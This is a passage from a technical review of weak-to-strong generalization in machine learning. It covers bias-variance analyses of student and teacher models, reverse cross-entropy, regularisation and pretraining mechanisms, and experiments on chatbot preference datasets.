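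The same rise and fall appears in later theory. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a two-layer image network trained on labels from a linear one. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but longer training can then make the student worse. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on the teacher's labels reduces that disagreement, and so lowers the limit on how much the student can improve on the teacher.

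### Disagreement and the average teacher

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find when disagreement becomes a gain. Their result covers squared error and the KL divergence, but the squared case is enough to see how it works. Let $g$ be the correct value at some input, $u$ the teacher's prediction and $v$ the student's. Expanding $(g-u)^2$ around $v$, averaging over training runs and rearranging gives

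$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(g-v)^2}_{\text{student's error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(g-u)^2}_{\text{teacher's error}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(v-u)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g-v)(u-v)\big]$$

The last term is zero if the student's prediction equals the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Xu and colleagues call this average the posterior mean teacher. When the student matches it, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by exactly the disagreement between student and teacher.

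Suppose the correct value is 1 and two equally likely teachers predict 0.5 and 0.9. Their average squared error is 0.13. A student that predicts 0.7 whichever teacher it learns from has an error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.04 is the teachers' variance. If the teachers predict 0.1 and 0.3 instead, their average error is 0.65, and a student that predicts 0.2 has an error of 0.64. The student removes the teachers' variance but keeps their bias, which accounts for nearly all of their error in the second case.

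A real student is usually trained on labels from only one teacher, so it is not obvious how it could match the average. Xu and colleagues give an example with a linear teacher whose weights vary randomly with variance $B$. The student is a very wide network with a fixed random first layer, trained on fewer examples than the input has dimensions. With $\gamma$ examples per input dimension, the disagreement approaches $B(1-\gamma)$ and the last term vanishes, so the student outperforms the teacher.

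The example is less encouraging than it seems. It scales the inputs so that the part the teachers have in common vanishes in the limit, and the average teacher predicts zero everywhere. The student does better than the teacher because it has too few examples to learn all of the teacher's random variation, and it would do best with no examples at all.

### Learning from an unsure teacher

For cross-entropy, the analysis favours students that make confident predictions, in line with the extra term that Burns and colleagues used. It also led Xu and colleagues to reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the two predictions. For a teacher's probabilities $p$ and a student's $q$, it is

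$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

Like the robust loss $1-q$, it is lowest when the student puts all its probability on a single class, in this case the one the teacher rates most likely. With two classes, the strength of the pull toward that class is the logarithm of the teacher's odds for it.

| Teacher's probability for "cat" | Best student, cross-entropy | Best student, reverse cross-entropy | Pull towards "cat", reverse |
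|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.501 | 0.501 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.20 |

An unsure teacher therefore influences the student only weakly, but this influence does not fade as the student approaches the teacher's probability. If the photograph in the last row shows a cat, reverse cross-entropy turns the teacher's slight mistake into a confident mistake by the student.

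To test the effect of uncertainty, Xu and colleagues moved the training labels towards one half without changing the preferred class, which made the teacher less sure but added no mistakes. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy remained accurate even when a label of 1 became about 0.5005, while the accuracy of those trained with ordinary cross-entropy dropped quickly.

### What the experiments measured

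Xu and colleagues also compared the losses on two datasets of chatbot replies that people had marked as preferred or rejected. A teacher from the GPT-2 or Qwen family of language models learned from 4,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled 4,000 others for a larger student. The table shows accuracy on another 4,000 examples for some of the teacher-student pairs. The combined loss uses reverse cross-entropy where the teacher is least confident and ordinary cross-entropy elsewhere.

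| Dataset | Teacher → student | Cross-entropy | Reverse | Extra confidence term | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | GPT2 → GPT2-Large | 93.88 | 94.55 | 94.51 | 94.78 |
| Harmless replies | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 96.03 | 94.93 | 95.65 | 96.08 |
| Helpful and harmless replies | GPT2 → GPT2-Large | 67.69 | 67.97 | 67.73 | 67.82 |
| Helpful and harmless replies | Qwen-1.8B → Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 67.73 | 69.20 |

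Reverse cross-entropy alone beat the ordinary loss on one of six pairs for the first dataset and on all six for the second. The combined loss beat the ordinary loss on all twelve pairs, by 0.03 to 3.17 points, averaging about 0.7. An accuracy of 68% on 4,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and Xu and colleagues reported the best of several settings for the combined loss, so its smaller gains are weak evidence of an improvement.

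They measured bias and variance on Amazon product reviews, using the cross-entropy split with the correct label as the target. They drew five separate sets of 10,000 reviews, trained a teacher on half of each set and its student on the other half, and repeated this with four random seeds. Bias was much larger than variance and made up most of the loss. Larger students mainly had lower bias, although the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student had a higher loss than the 7-billion one. Training students on the combined predictions of several teachers also lowered the loss, mostly by reducing variance.

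The average-teacher argument explains the gain from combining teachers better than it explains the larger gain from increasing student size. Every student in a family learned from the same teacher model, so a fall in bias probably came from what the larger students had learned before fine-tuning.

### Regularisation and pretraining

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the gain to differences in how the two models learn. In their simplest case, both models use ridge regression, and the student corrects for a teacher whose weight penalty is too small. In the one-direction example used for weight penalties, an unpenalised teacher has an error of 0.25, and a student that shrinks the teacher's weight by a fifth has an error of 0.20. If the teacher has already shrunk its weight by a fifth, shrinking it by another fifth raises the error to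 0.23.

Moniri and Hassani prove that a ridge student never beats a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best value, which is the noise variance times the ratio of input dimensions to training examples. If the teacher's penalty is smaller, a student with more examples than dimensions can always beat the teacher with a small enough penalty. A student with fewer examples than dimensions needs a penalty in a middle range, and sometimes no penalty works.

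Their other two mechanisms depend on pretraining, the general training a model gets before fine-tuning. A student that learned a direction close to the true weights during pretraining can penalise its weights less along that direction and outperform even a teacher with the best penalty. In simulations, the student outperformed such a teacher only when the learned direction was close enough to the true one.

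The third mechanism involves a task with an easy part and a hard part. Their example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires vocabulary and reasoning. Vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the language, while reasoning is hard to learn but useful everywhere. The teacher learns only the vocabulary. The student already has the reasoning from pretraining, so after one training step on the teacher's labels it has both. Too much training on those labels could make it lose the reasoning. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, larger students had lower bias, which fits this mechanism better than it fits averaging.

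### Mistakes that remain

Without pretraining, the student cannot learn what its teacher cannot represent. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed a narrow teacher and an infinitely wide student, both with fixed random features. As training continues, the student's bias falls and the variance it inherits from the teacher rises, until the student reproduces the teacher exactly. If the teacher can represent the whole target, stopping at the right time can reduce the student's error to about the square of the teacher's, for example from 0.01 to the order of 0.0001. If 1% of the target is a fine pattern the teacher cannot represent, the student's error stays at around 1% or more at every stopping time. The formulas behind these results rest on an unproved assumption about random networks, but they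 match simulations closely.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for linear regression in *What Makes a Strong Model?*. The student can filter out noise from the teacher's training, but what the teacher's features miss limits the student's performance.

Pretraining can fill such a gap if the student has already learned the missing part and the teacher's labels don't contradict it. In Moniri and Hassani's model, the labels contain nothing about the hard skill. But a teacher that labels every hairless cat a dog contradicts what the student has learned. Averaging many teachers trained on the same annotators' labels gives the same wrong answer, and a stronger penalty only makes that answer less confident. Pretraining may even make the mistake easier to copy, because a student that recognises hairless cats as a group needs to learn only one exception.

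A teacher's confident mistakes are especially harmful when the new inputs differ from those it was trained on. *Trust Functions* (2026), which treats the problem as deciding which of the teacher's labels to use, notes that such mistakes can then destabilise the student's training entirely. It also notes that students trained on a weaker model's labels still do worse than models trained on correct labels.
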